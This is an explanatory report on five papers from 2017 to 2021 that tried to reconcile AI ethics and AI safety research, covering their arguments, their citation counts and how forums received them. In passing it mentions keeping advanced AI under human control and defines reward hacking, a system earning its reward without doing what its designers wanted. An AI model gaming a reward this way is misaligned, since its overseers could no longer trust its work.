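# Who cited the papers connecting near-term and long-term AI concerns, and whether they changed research

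## The two research communities and the papers that tried to connect them

AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, and focus on present harms such as biased algorithms and the loss of privacy. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, including very capable future ones, reliable and under human control. From about 2015 to 2021, many writers called present harms "near-term" concerns and the risks of much more advanced AI "long-term" concerns. People working on one set often complained publicly about the attention the other received.

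Between 2017 and early 2021, seven researchers, writing alone or in pairs, published five "bridging papers" arguing that the two groups had more in common than their quarrel suggested. Most are short, the later ones cite the earlier ones, and all recommend changes in what researchers do.

### Two fields with different homes

AI ethics and AI safety share a purpose, and the mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, put the difference between them down mostly to emphasis. On his account, AI safety researchers ask what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and how to avoid a system whose goals clash with human values. AI ethics researchers work on bias and social justice, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and AI's energy use. His account of AI safety leans towards the extreme end of the field, whereas *Concrete Problems in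 AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, dealt with unintended harm from fairly ordinary machine-learning systems.

Worry about advanced AI is nearly as old as AI itself. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most AI researchers turned to narrow systems and grew wary of grand forecasts. Then, in the 2010s, deep learning led to practical applications ranging from medical diagnosis to self-driving cars, which made questions about existing AI pressing and the old forecasts seem less far-fetched. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a series of celebrity warnings led people to take the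 long-term view seriously, and a backlash followed.

The people who held that view worked largely at a few small institutes. These were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in Washington and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. AI ethics had its own centres, including the AI Now Institute at New York University. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge covered questions from both communities. It opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley and a ten-year grant of £10 million, according to Armstrong's (2017) interview with its director in *AI*.

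Two conferences gave AI ethics a regular place to publish, and both began in February 2018. The one now called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency, was known as FAT* until after its 2020 meeting. It grew out of a workshop series that had run for more than four years. For the first conference, the organisers expected over 450 people at the New York University law school for 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials, according to the press release on the ACM FAccT website. It covered algorithmic systems already in use or close to it. One of the two prize-winning papers examined a risk-prediction tool that helps staff of a child-maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to follow up. The MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and three technology companies funded the conference.

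The other conference, AIES (for AI, ethics and society), met in New Orleans three weeks earlier and covered both sets of concerns from the start. Its call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed fairness and transparency alongside "Human-level AI", "Controlling AI" and value alignment (getting an AI system to act on the values people want it to have). On the first full morning, the same person chaired an hour on value alignment and, immediately afterwards, an hour on bias and fairness, according to the *Program Guide* (2018). The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Future of Life Institute, IBM and an accounting firm. Registration sold out at more than 300 people, according to a retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

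AIES is therefore an "AI ethics venue" in a looser sense than FAccT. Anyone who sorts researchers by where they publish will count some work on advanced AI as ethics just because it appeared at AIES. AI safety is harder to identify by venue, because much of the long-term writing that the bridging papers discuss came out as books, preprints and institute reports, such as Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance for the Future of Humanity Institute.

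### How "near-term" and "long-term" became names for people

Writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to distinguish issues in several ways at once, not only by date. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found that a single author could define the two labels by different criteria. In a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by time, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or far more, once AI is much more advanced.

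The labels soon came to describe people as well. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that hand-wringing over superintelligence distracted from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into machine-learning systems. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Some long-term writers, in turn, suggested that their problems were far more important than any near-term concern. Baum called the two sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the radically transformative AI that may come later. He admitted that this was a generalisation and that some experts supported both claims.

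The two sides were probably not equally hostile. In 2024, Häggström set out to describe two camps accusing each other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He openly sympathizes mostly with AI safety. Also, someone who thinks a rival's problem is comparatively tiny has little need to ask the rival to be silent.

The labels could obscure what people disagreed about, as one exchange shows. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, because experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for concern did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on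 it yet, rather than about timing.

The labels have also become outdated. Häggström proposed dropping them because the forecast time until AI reached a civilisation-changing level had fallen from decades in 2020 to, in many forecasts, less than ten years by 2024. He thought it would be confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts thought it might happen within the decade. The bridging papers date from the earlier period, when advanced AI still looked far enough away for the contrast to make sense.

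### Two attempts at reconciliation

Baum's 2018 paper was the earliest of the five. It went online in 2017 and appeared in print in November 2018, as eight pages in the journal *AI & Society*. Baum, who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had the practical aim of letting people pursue any activities that help with both near-term and long-term AI without first settling which matters more.

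He looked for those activities by dividing the factions differently. He observed that both presentists and futurists include some people who care mainly about what AI does to society and others who care mainly about the intellectual achievement of building it. He called these groups "societalists" and "intellectualists", sided with the societalists, and argued that this was the division worth debating. He also rewrote Crawford's newspaper passage to reflect this division, making "intellectual triumphalism" the distraction and listing workplace inequality, medical safety, military ethics, and a possible threat to human existence among the neglected problems.

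Baum then named three means by which societalists could serve both sets of concerns:

- They can change the social norms of AI research, so that more researchers try to benefit society through their work.
- They can do technical research that makes any AI system more beneficial. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei had described as relevant to near-term and long-term AI alike.
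- They can support policy that helps in both periods, for instance by bringing people with AI expertise into government or by wording rules generally enough to outlast today's technology.

Baum's argument about norms is the one most likely to divide his readers. He advised stressing near-term issues because AI researchers already found those easier to care about. He expected some of the researchers drawn in this way to reflect on the ethics of future generations and take up long-term concerns too. He also expected the norms to last until today's long-term AI became near-term. Baum considered all this a gain for both sides, but a presentist who thought long-term AI a distraction could fairly have read it as a plan to recruit researchers to long-term work. Where the two sides wanted to spend the same budget on different things, he suggested little beyond ordinary political compromise.

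*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) appeared in a more prominent journal but was much shorter. It fills pages 5 and 6 of the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal from the *Nature* group, which invited the paper, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of that centre, and Stephen Cave was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

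They argued that people were wrong to see the two sets of issues as disconnected, and they gave each community a reason to take the other's work seriously. Long-termists should pay attention to the short term because present research directions, policies and collaborations could change how the long term turns out. Short-termists could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning. In their argument, "long-term" covered large-scale job losses as well as superintelligence.

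The exchange is uneven, though. Long-termists get a reason that follows from goals they already have, while short-termists get an offer of help with forecasting, which a researcher who audits bail software may not feel they need. Evidence that ignoring advanced AI makes work on present harms worse would have persuaded such a reader more.

### Four dimensions in place of two labels

Baum, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, had wanted to join two groups. Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence doubted that "near-term" and "long-term" described the groups well. They also worried that talk of two camps encouraged researchers to make unfounded assumptions about each other. Their six-page paper appeared at AIES in New York in February 2020.

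They use "AI ethics and society" to mean the whole community of researchers trying to make AI safe and beneficial, which can confuse readers. The term covers people who study the risks of superintelligence as well as people who study biased algorithms.

In place of the two labels they put four dimensions, each of them a spectrum. One of their own questions shows how these work: could the injustices that current algorithmic systems perpetuate have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality? Under the old labels this would normally count as a near-term issue, because the software already exists. The four dimensions pull it apart:

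- *Capabilities* concerns whether the issue arises from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones. This one arises from current systems.
- *Impacts* concerns whether the effects are immediate or reach far into the future. Here they may last for generations.
- *Certainty* concerns how well researchers understand the issue. They have documented the bias itself fairly well, while its effect on society fifty years from now is guesswork.
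- *Extremity* concerns the scale of the impact. One unfair decision affects one person and those close to them, but an entrenched pattern could affect a whole population.

Prunkl and Whittlestone posed the question and placed it on the first two dimensions; the other two placements follow from their definitions. They thought that issues of this kind, with modest technology and distant consequences, got too little study because they fell between the two clusters. They also charted institutes by capabilities and impacts. They placed AI Now in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford studied mostly long-term effects, from systems at many levels of capability. The Leverhulme Centre covered a much wider area of the chart.

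They asked researchers to do three things. Researchers should define "near-term" and "long-term" when they use them, and above all should distinguish the timing of impacts from the level of AI capability. They should state the beliefs behind their priorities, such as how fast they expect AI to advance. And they should try to understand the assumptions of people who choose different priorities. Conferences, workshops and journals could host that debate.

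None of this ends the conflict, and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not claim it would. They suspected that a central cause of the divide was the tension between working on problems that may be extreme and those that researchers understand well. Some people also believe that we owe more to those alive today, or to the worst off. Better vocabulary would help these people see exactly where they disagree, but it might just as easily confirm that their disagreement is real.

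### Shared ground in the middle, and agreement on policy alone

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum again looked for common ground, this time in the years between the near term and the long term. The full-length article, with 56 references, appeared in the journal *Information* in May 2020, while Baum was still at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He was extending *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), in which Parson, Re, Solow-Niederman and colleagues had pointed to a neglected middle region where AI transforms society but stays mostly under human control.

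Baum defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and the medium term as whatever lies between them. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" holds that some part of the medium term matters from both the presentist and the futurist perspective. For example, a presentist who opposes autonomous weapons because current systems cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians has reason to ask whether the next generation could. Those same weapons also matter to a futurist if they would feed an arms race towards more advanced AI.

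Baum acknowledged that the hypothesis might fail because the medium term could be a "dead zone", too opaque to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. He tested the hypothesis on four areas. He found strong support for it in governance institutions, because bodies that governments set up now can last for decades, and some support in military and national security communities. The support was unclear for collective action among AI developers and for corporate development.

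Baum also pointed out a larger gap. Bridging the divide depends on whether actual presentists and futurists would, on reflection, care about the medium term. He reasoned from what their stated views implied and left it to others to survey them. He also left a section on medium-term AI techniques almost empty, as an invitation to computer scientists. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an undated essay from the University of Cambridge, made a similar case and specified a window of 5 to 15 years, near enough to ground in current trends and far enough off that the effects are not yet entrenched.

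The last paper, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), had a more modest aim than the earlier search for a shared subject. It accepted that the two communities might go on disagreeing, provided that they could back the same policies. It borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties agree on a practical measure without reconciling their reasons for it. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks impossible to resolve for now and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas's best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

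Norms for publishing AI research are one example of how this would work. One researcher might want caution because criminals could misuse a new language model next year, and another because open publication might one day spread far more dangerous systems, but both can support the same review before release. Stix and Maas's other candidates included measures to protect public discourse from AI-driven disinformation and research on which policy tools, such as codes of ethics or audits, have any effect.

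Stix and Maas based much of their case on timing. They argued that AI policy was young and that its terms would become difficult to change within years, so a community that squabbled in front of officials risked looking like a set of interest groups. As evidence, they cited biologists who came together over recombinant DNA in the 1970s and scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War, both of whom shaped policy, and a public feud that hurt nanotechnology. These three cases make it plausible that unity helps researchers influence policy, but they cannot show that it was the cause. Stix and Maas conceded that an agreement between the communities could be brittle when conditions change, and that a loosely worded one might produce only broad principles that commit nobody to anything.

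Stix was a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. Maas was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when *Bridging the gap* came out in *AI and Ethics* in January 2021, but he had written most of it on a doctoral grant from the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, according to its funding note. The paper is eleven pages long.

### Who was asking, and for what

Baum, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Prunkl and Maas, four of the seven authors, worked at institutes concerned with catastrophic risk. Each of the five papers was written or co-written by at least one of them. Cave and Whittlestone worked at the Leverhulme Centre, which had a broader remit, and Stix worked at a technical university. None of the seven listed an affiliation with AI Now or any other centre devoted to present harms, and none of the papers appeared at FAccT.

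Some of these authors also belonged to the same small circle. Maas spoke in the same one-hour session as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh at the first AIES, and he commented on a draft of Baum's 2020 paper. The name of a person's institute is weak evidence of what that person cares about, and Prunkl and Whittlestone described their own research as being about the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI. Still, the invitation to cooperate came mostly from one side of the divide, and AI ethics researchers had some reason to notice that.

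The requests also differ in how easily an outsider could tell whether anyone followed them. New terms and joint policy proposals appear in print, but researchers may change what they care about, or sincerely try to understand a rival's assumptions, without publishing anything that shows it.

| Paper | Venue and length | What it asked researchers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Baum (2018) | *AI & Society*, 8 pages | Stop debating near-term against long-term; promote concern for society among AI researchers, and technical work and policy that serve both |
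| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) | *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2 pages | Take the other community's work seriously and look for links between the issues |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) | AIES, 6 pages | Specify what "near-term" and "long-term" refer to, state the beliefs behind priorities, and learn the assumptions of others |
| Baum (2020) | *Information*, full-length article | Study medium-term AI as a subject that both sides may find important |
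| Stix and Maas (2021) | *AI and Ethics*, 11 pages | Cooperate on selected policies without first agreeing on the reasons for them |

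## How often the papers are cited, and in which fields

In April 2026 Crossref, a nonprofit organisation that registers academic publications, recorded 28 citations of Baum's 2018 paper. That is not many for a paper meant to reconcile two research communities. To interpret the count, we also need to know which citations Crossref leaves out and who cited the paper.

### What a citation count includes

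Crossref counts citations using the reference lists that publishers send it. When a publisher registers an article, it assigns the article a DOI, a permanent identifying code, and can deposit the reference list at the same time. Crossref's software tries to match each reference to the DOI of an earlier work, and each match adds one to that work's count. Crossref misses a citation if the publisher deposits no references, if the citing text didn't come through a publisher that works with Crossref, or if the match fails.

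Google Scholar's software crawls the web for anything that looks like scholarship, so it picks up preprints, theses and institute reports as well as journal articles. Its totals are usually higher for that reason, but it can count the same work twice, once as a preprint and once as a published paper. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, left preprints out of their study of the two fields partly to avoid this double counting. Both databases miss most forum posts.

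Crossref misses more citations from AI safety researchers than from AI ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers often release new work as preprints and blog posts, while most FAccT papers appear in proceedings from the ACM, which registers its papers with Crossref. A citation of Baum in a blog post doesn't add to his count, but one in a FAccT paper normally should. So the Crossref figure is a poor guide to how AI safety researchers received the paper and a better guide to how AI ethics researchers did. Most of the bridging authors were addressing the ethics researchers from outside that community.

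Matching can also fail because of a wrong DOI. The preprint of Baum's paper on his institute's website lists a DOI ending in 0760-1, but the publisher's page and Crossref use one ending in 0734-3. Anyone without a subscription will read the free preprint, and an author who copies its DOI will create a citation that points to another article or to nothing. Anyone who looks up the paper's citation count with that DOI will also get the wrong number.

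Citations of Baum's paper also differ in the year they give. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh gave the correct DOI but dated the paper 2017, while most later authors use 2018, the year of the printed issue. This can cause errors when software has to match a reference without a DOI, because it then relies on details such as the year.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper has similar problems. The University of Cambridge's repository holds the accepted version of *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* under a separate DOI, so a database has to recognise two records as one paper. ÓhÉigeartaigh's surname also varies. His centre writes it as two words, the journal writes it as one, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's reference list, in an entry for a different paper, turns the first letter into a middle initial. Each of these problems probably loses the paper one or two citations at most, but that is a noticeable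 share of a total of 28.

### What 28 citations amount to

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so the usual correction is to divide the total by the paper's age. Baum's paper appeared in print in November 2018, about 7.4 years before Crossref's count of 28 citations, which gives 3.8 citations a year. Counting from its online release in 2017 lowers the rate to a little over three a year. The count includes only citations from publishers that deposit their references with Crossref.

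Crossref can't supply a comparable figure for the obvious famous paper from either field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Baum's example of research useful to both sides, is a preprint on a server that registers its DOIs with a different agency. On the ethics side, *Gender Shades* is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of how commercial face-analysis software performs on people of different sex and skin colour. It appeared at the first FAccT conference, whose proceedings were published in a series that does not assign DOIs. Comparing a Google Scholar total for either paper with a Crossref total for Baum would mostly measure the difference between the databases.

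Reference lists allow a cruder comparison. *Concrete Problems* is cited by Baum (2018), by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and by both of the recent large studies of the divide. Roytburg and Miller credit it with defining a technical research agenda for AI safety, built around five problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Giving researchers a list of problems they can start on immediately is one of the surest ways to collect citations, and none of the bridging papers did this. A low count next to *Concrete Problems* therefore partly reflects genre, since position papers that call for cooperation have a smaller natural audience than research agendas do.

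### Fourteen citing works

Citation totals don't show who cited the papers, so the citing works have to be examined individually. A hand search found fourteen works that cite at least one of the five bridging papers. Five come from the list of citing articles on the journal's page for Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh. Four are the later bridging papers, each of which cites at least one earlier one. The other five are papers and institute reports on the divide or on AI risk that name a bridging paper in their text or references. The count excludes forum posts.

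The fourteen works are a small convenience sample. Four of them cite Baum (2018), for which Crossref counts 28 citations, so the search found about one in seven of the works citing that paper. The sample also leans towards writing about the divide, because much of the search focused on such writing.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) is a fifteenth, borderline candidate. It concedes that giving priority to the long term can appear "harsh" because doing so ignores current issues, which is very close to a remark in Baum's paper. The reference attached to the passage is probably to Baum, but that is too uncertain to count.

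| Field of the citing work | Works | Of which by bridging authors or close colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT papers | 0 | 0 |
| AIES papers | 1 | 1 |
| AI ethics articles and institute reports | 5 | 1 |
| Governance and law | 1 | 1 |
| Other writing about the divide | 4 | 2 |
| Technical safety | 0 | 0 |
| Existential-risk research | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated applied work | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 6 |

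The table groups papers by subject, except that it lists any paper from FAccT or AIES under its conference. Some papers could fit in more than one row. Stix and Maas's paper is in the governance row because it is about AI policy, although it appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Grouping by journal instead would leave the governance row empty.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper has the most citations in the sample, at least eight. Stix and Maas's has three, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's has at least two. Stix and Maas's paper is the only work in the sample that certainly cites Baum's 2020 article on the medium term. These counts are not a reliable ranking, because five of the eight citations to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper come from the journal's list, and the search had no equivalent list for the other papers.

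The page for *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* lists five citing articles, the only part of the sample that nobody chose for its interest in the divide. Only one, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, is about the dispute that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted to settle. It appeared in *AI and Ethics*, as did an article on the harm that AI hype does to society and the planet. An article in *Scientific Reports* on building responsibility into intelligent systems also belongs to AI ethics, broadly understood. The other two are a qualitative study in *AI & Society* of what the public thinks about military AI, and an article in *Information Systems Frontiers* that uses large-scale analysis of opinions to find out what helps or hinders companies in adopting AI. The readers of these two articles are not the people whom Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were asking to take each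 other's work seriously.

A raw count gives all five citations the same weight. That is reasonable for measuring how many people have found the paper useful for anything, but a measure of how the two communities received it should exclude the defence and business studies, which leaves three of the five citations on this list.

Five articles are too few to justify applying that 40% discount to every bridging paper's total. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of unrelated work could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The sample is also not random. All five articles were published in 2023 or 2024, in journals from the same publisher as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper, which suggests that the page shows only recent citations from the publisher's own titles. Such a list would omit any citations from FAccT papers.

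### How much of it is the authors themselves

Six of the fourteen works came from the bridging authors or people close to them. Some of these citations were routine. Baum cited his own 2018 paper in 2020 because he was reusing its terms, "presentist" and "futurist". Stix and Maas cited all four of the earlier papers because they were adding to the same argument. Such citations show that the authors were reading one another, which was already clear.

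Shared workplaces account for more of the citations. When Prunkl and Whittlestone cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper, Whittlestone worked at the centre Cave directed. Maas worked at ÓhÉigeartaigh's centre. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay criticising people who dismiss existential risk from AI, quotes Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on how present decisions can constrain future ones. Its author, the philosopher Huw Price, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which ÓhÉigeartaigh later ran. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also cited Baum, who worked on another continent and shared no institute with them. That citation is in the count of six because they were bridging authors too.

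*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, contains a summary of Stix and Maas's paper that Stix and Maas wrote themselves. It looks independent because it is written in the third person and explains what "Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argue". The institute chose to print it, which is some evidence of interest from an ethics organisation, but weaker evidence than a summary by one of the institute's own staff would be.

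The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), posted on 9 March, called Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper "much needed" a month after they presented it at AIES. That June, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* set out the paper's four dimensions and praised it for giving researchers "concrete language and tools" for talking about one another's work. The web summary and the report count as one item in the sample. They are the clearest early sign that someone on the ethics side with no evident tie to Prunkl and Whittlestone welcomed the paper.

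It is also the only outside work before 2023. Of the six works in the sample from 2019 to 2021, five came from the bridging authors. Of the eight from 2023 onwards, all but Price's essay came from outside the circle. These include *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, both of which cite Stix and Maas. Taken at face value, this pattern suggests that the papers circulated among their authors for a few years and then reached outside readers, around the time public argument about AI risk became much louder. But the timing of the publisher's list exaggerates the pattern, because it leaves out any outsiders who cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in 2020 or 2021. With a full list of citing works, the pattern might be much weaker.

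Crossref doesn't adjust its counts for any of this. If it matched the citations from all four later bridging papers, at most 24 of the 28 citations of Baum's paper came from other works, or 3.2 a year since the printed issue.

The sample excludes institute web pages that help people find the papers, because they are publicity by the authors' own employers and associates. For example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's article on its website, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of Prunkl's institute at Oxford, includes Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper in its list of research papers.

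### FAccT, AIES and the governance literature

None of the fourteen is a FAccT paper, and the only AIES paper is Prunkl and Whittlestone's own. This is discouraging, because the bridging papers were partly meant to reach AI ethics researchers, but a search this small could easily produce that result by chance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 942 FAccT papers between 2018 and July 2025. If 1% of them cited a bridging paper, that would be about nine papers, and a search that mostly followed writing about the divide could miss them all.

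The Crossref figure gives a firmer limit, at least for Baum. At least three of his 28 citations came from journal articles, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Stix and Maas, and Baum himself. Even if the other 25 all came from FAccT and AIES, they would be only 1.4% of the 1,775 papers those conferences published in that period. Crossref will have missed some citations from conference papers, so the true ceiling is higher, but even if it missed two for every one it caught, the share would be about 4%. The real share is almost certainly far lower, since people other than the bridging authors very likely cited him outside these conferences too.

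This limit applies to one paper out of five. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh may well have done better, given the prominence of their journal.

A low citation rate may reflect that most work at FAccT and AIES doesn't discuss AI safety, rather than that ethics researchers saw the bridging papers and rejected them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to check the full text of nearly every paper from the two conferences for references to the safety field, and 75% had none. In their collection of 1,780 safety papers, 60% never referred to AI ethics. They read 272 papers themselves to check the model's scores for how deeply papers engaged with the other field. They did not check its judgments of whether a paper mentioned the other field at all, so both percentages are best treated as approximate.

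Citations of the bridging papers would be most likely in the remaining quarter of the ethics papers, about 440. Most of these mention AI safety only in passing. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scoring, about 70 FAccT and AIES papers go further, either by engaging with the safety field's positions or by arguing that the two fields' concerns are connected. The absence of any citation to the five bridging papers would be more significant in one of these 70 than in a paper on bias in a hiring tool, because the 70 discuss the same relationship between the fields as the bridging papers.

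A missing citation could mislead. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), which Whittlestone co-wrote for AIES, draws on both AI Now's report about gender and race in the AI industry and Stuart Russell's book about keeping advanced AI under control. The bridging papers recommended combining near-term and long-term work in this way, but a citation count detects this only when a paper also cites one of the five. Roytburg and Miller avoided citation data because they considered it noisy and an imperfect signal of how people receive ideas, and studied who writes papers with whom instead. Coauthorship data suits their question of how separate the communities are, but identifying who read Baum or Prunkl and Whittlestone requires checking reference lists.

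The only governance paper in the sample is by Stix and Maas, who were themselves bridging authors. Governance research should be more likely to cite the five papers, since three of them made recommendations about policy or institutions and the subject draws people from both communities. But the search did not cover law reviews or policy journals systematically, so the scarcity of governance papers is even weaker evidence than the absence of FAccT papers. The sample also has no technical safety papers, and Crossref would be little help in finding them because much of that literature is in preprints and posts it doesn't include.

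Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released annotated data identifying the 70 or so papers that deal seriously with AI safety. Someone could check those papers' reference lists for the five titles in a day or two, which would settle the question at least for the two ethics conferences.

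## How AI safety forums and research institutes received the papers

AI safety researchers do much of their arguing on three public websites. LessWrong is a general forum about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum is a narrower companion for technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Effective Altruism Forum is for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, many of whom worry about advanced AI. A post on any of the three can circulate for years without adding to a paper's Crossref citation count. Posts also include readers' reasons for liking or disliking a paper, which reference lists don't.

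The strongest evidence of influence would be a reader who changed their mind, or began to work differently, after reading one of the five papers. Nearly all the reactions below are much weaker evidence, because they come from readers who already held the view and were pleased to see it in print.

### A point-by-point response

The most detailed forum response the search found was to Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper. MichaelA (2020), in *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, discussed it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 March 2020, about a month after AIES. He thought it made several interesting and probably valuable points, and that much of its value lay in the four dimensions.

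He accepted most of the framework. He called it "true and important" that each dimension is a spectrum. He pointed out that, as a consequence, AI could become much more advanced without coming close to human-level general intelligence, so researchers should ask what problems those intermediate systems would raise. He also strongly agreed that researchers should try to understand the assumptions behind other people's priorities, but he added that a decent part of his own recent work already had a similar goal, so he didn't need persuading on this point.

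He objected mainly to two of the paper's examples, the injustices of current algorithmic systems and AI's effect on privacy norms, because he couldn't see how either would have very long-lasting effects. He suspected that part of the problem was the phrase "very long-lasting". Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, use it to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, while Prunkl and Whittlestone may have meant decades, or a century or two. If so, he wrote, the disagreement was about more than wording, because effects on that shorter timescale were not his key concern and he wouldn't necessarily mind much if researchers neglected them.

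In making this objection, MichaelA followed the paper's advice to readers. He separated AI's capabilities from the timing of its impacts, said what he meant by "long", and stated the belief behind his priorities. The new vocabulary showed exactly where the disagreement lay and how large it was. His priorities did not change. He conceded that he had spent little time on such questions, which was the neglect criticized in the paper, and said he was open to persuasion but thought it unlikely.

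*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, which Whittlestone later co-wrote, supplies some of the missing mechanism. The forum post presenting it lists several routes to long-term effects and says that AI could have such effects without reaching human-level general intelligence. For many of them, a collection of AI services that could together do almost any task would be enough, and a less complete collection might be. The survey answers only part of the objection, because the complete collection is a long way from the software that courts and employers were using in 2020.

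A smaller complaint from MichaelA was that "AI ethics and society" was a poor name for the whole community because it didn't seem to cover technical AI safety. He preferred "AI safety and governance" or "AI alignment". He was right about the omission, but his alternatives leave out other people in the community, since few who study biased hiring software would say they work on alignment.

His other complaint was about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone had suggested that someone who believes in helping the worst off first will probably work on fairness or social justice. He replied, tentatively, that the same belief could lead to work on existential risk if the person also thinks that future people's interests count as much as those of people alive now, or that preventing a catastrophe could spare many people a lasting totalitarian regime. This argument only gives people a reason to move from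 present harms to long-term work, not the other way. Baum's 2018 advice about norms also leaned toward long-term work.

The post received 18 points, possibly from fewer than 18 people, because the forum gives more weight to votes from established members. It received no comments, so nobody there defended the examples he had doubted or reported that the paper had changed their view.

### Two other notices in the same week

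Rohin Shah, who wrote much of the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of AI safety research, had summarised the paper three days earlier. MichaelA found that summary only after writing his own commentary, so the two men formed their opinions separately. Shah agreed that "near-term" and "long-term" often seem to mean many different things, and he supported efforts to be more precise. He also raised a complaint that he clearly had before reading the paper. "Long-term" suggests effects that people will feel only in the far future, he wrote, although many people work on those effects because they see a significant chance of them within a few decades. Four years later, Häggström gave much the same reason for dropping the labels.

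The summary appeared in the section on strategy and policy, well below the issue's highlights, which included John Wentworth's post *Demons in Imperfect Search*, about a technical problem in machine learning. The list of links on that post's page shows the newsletter issue with 11 points, but that score is for the whole issue and is weak evidence of how readers received any one item.

Shah may have included Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper mainly because he followed the Future of Humanity Institute's output, rather than for its subject. The institute listed five papers presented at AIES that February, and the newsletter covered at least four of them, including papers on how companies might share enormous profits from AI, whether publishing AI research helps criminals, and what happens when AI systems need less data. Shah wrote mainly for people trying to solve the technical alignment problem,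 who had the least professional reason to care how two research communities describe each other. He explained in another issue that he usually kept governance papers out of the highlights because of this audience, although he liked them a lot.

The earliest of the three notices came from the ethics side, when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute welcomed the paper on 9 March. The institute described the divide as "artificial" and the research community as polarised. It said it was receptive because its staff already used a similar framework of their own in public consultations, including work that contributed to the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, a statement of principles. Like MichaelA, the institute recognised its existing practice in the paper.

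Both readers approved of the four dimensions, but they would have disagreed about where particular issues belong on them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute included race relations and power dynamics among the long-term impacts of AI. Five days later, MichaelA doubted that injustices caused by current systems would have very long-lasting effects. Approval of the framework is therefore weak evidence of agreement about what to study.

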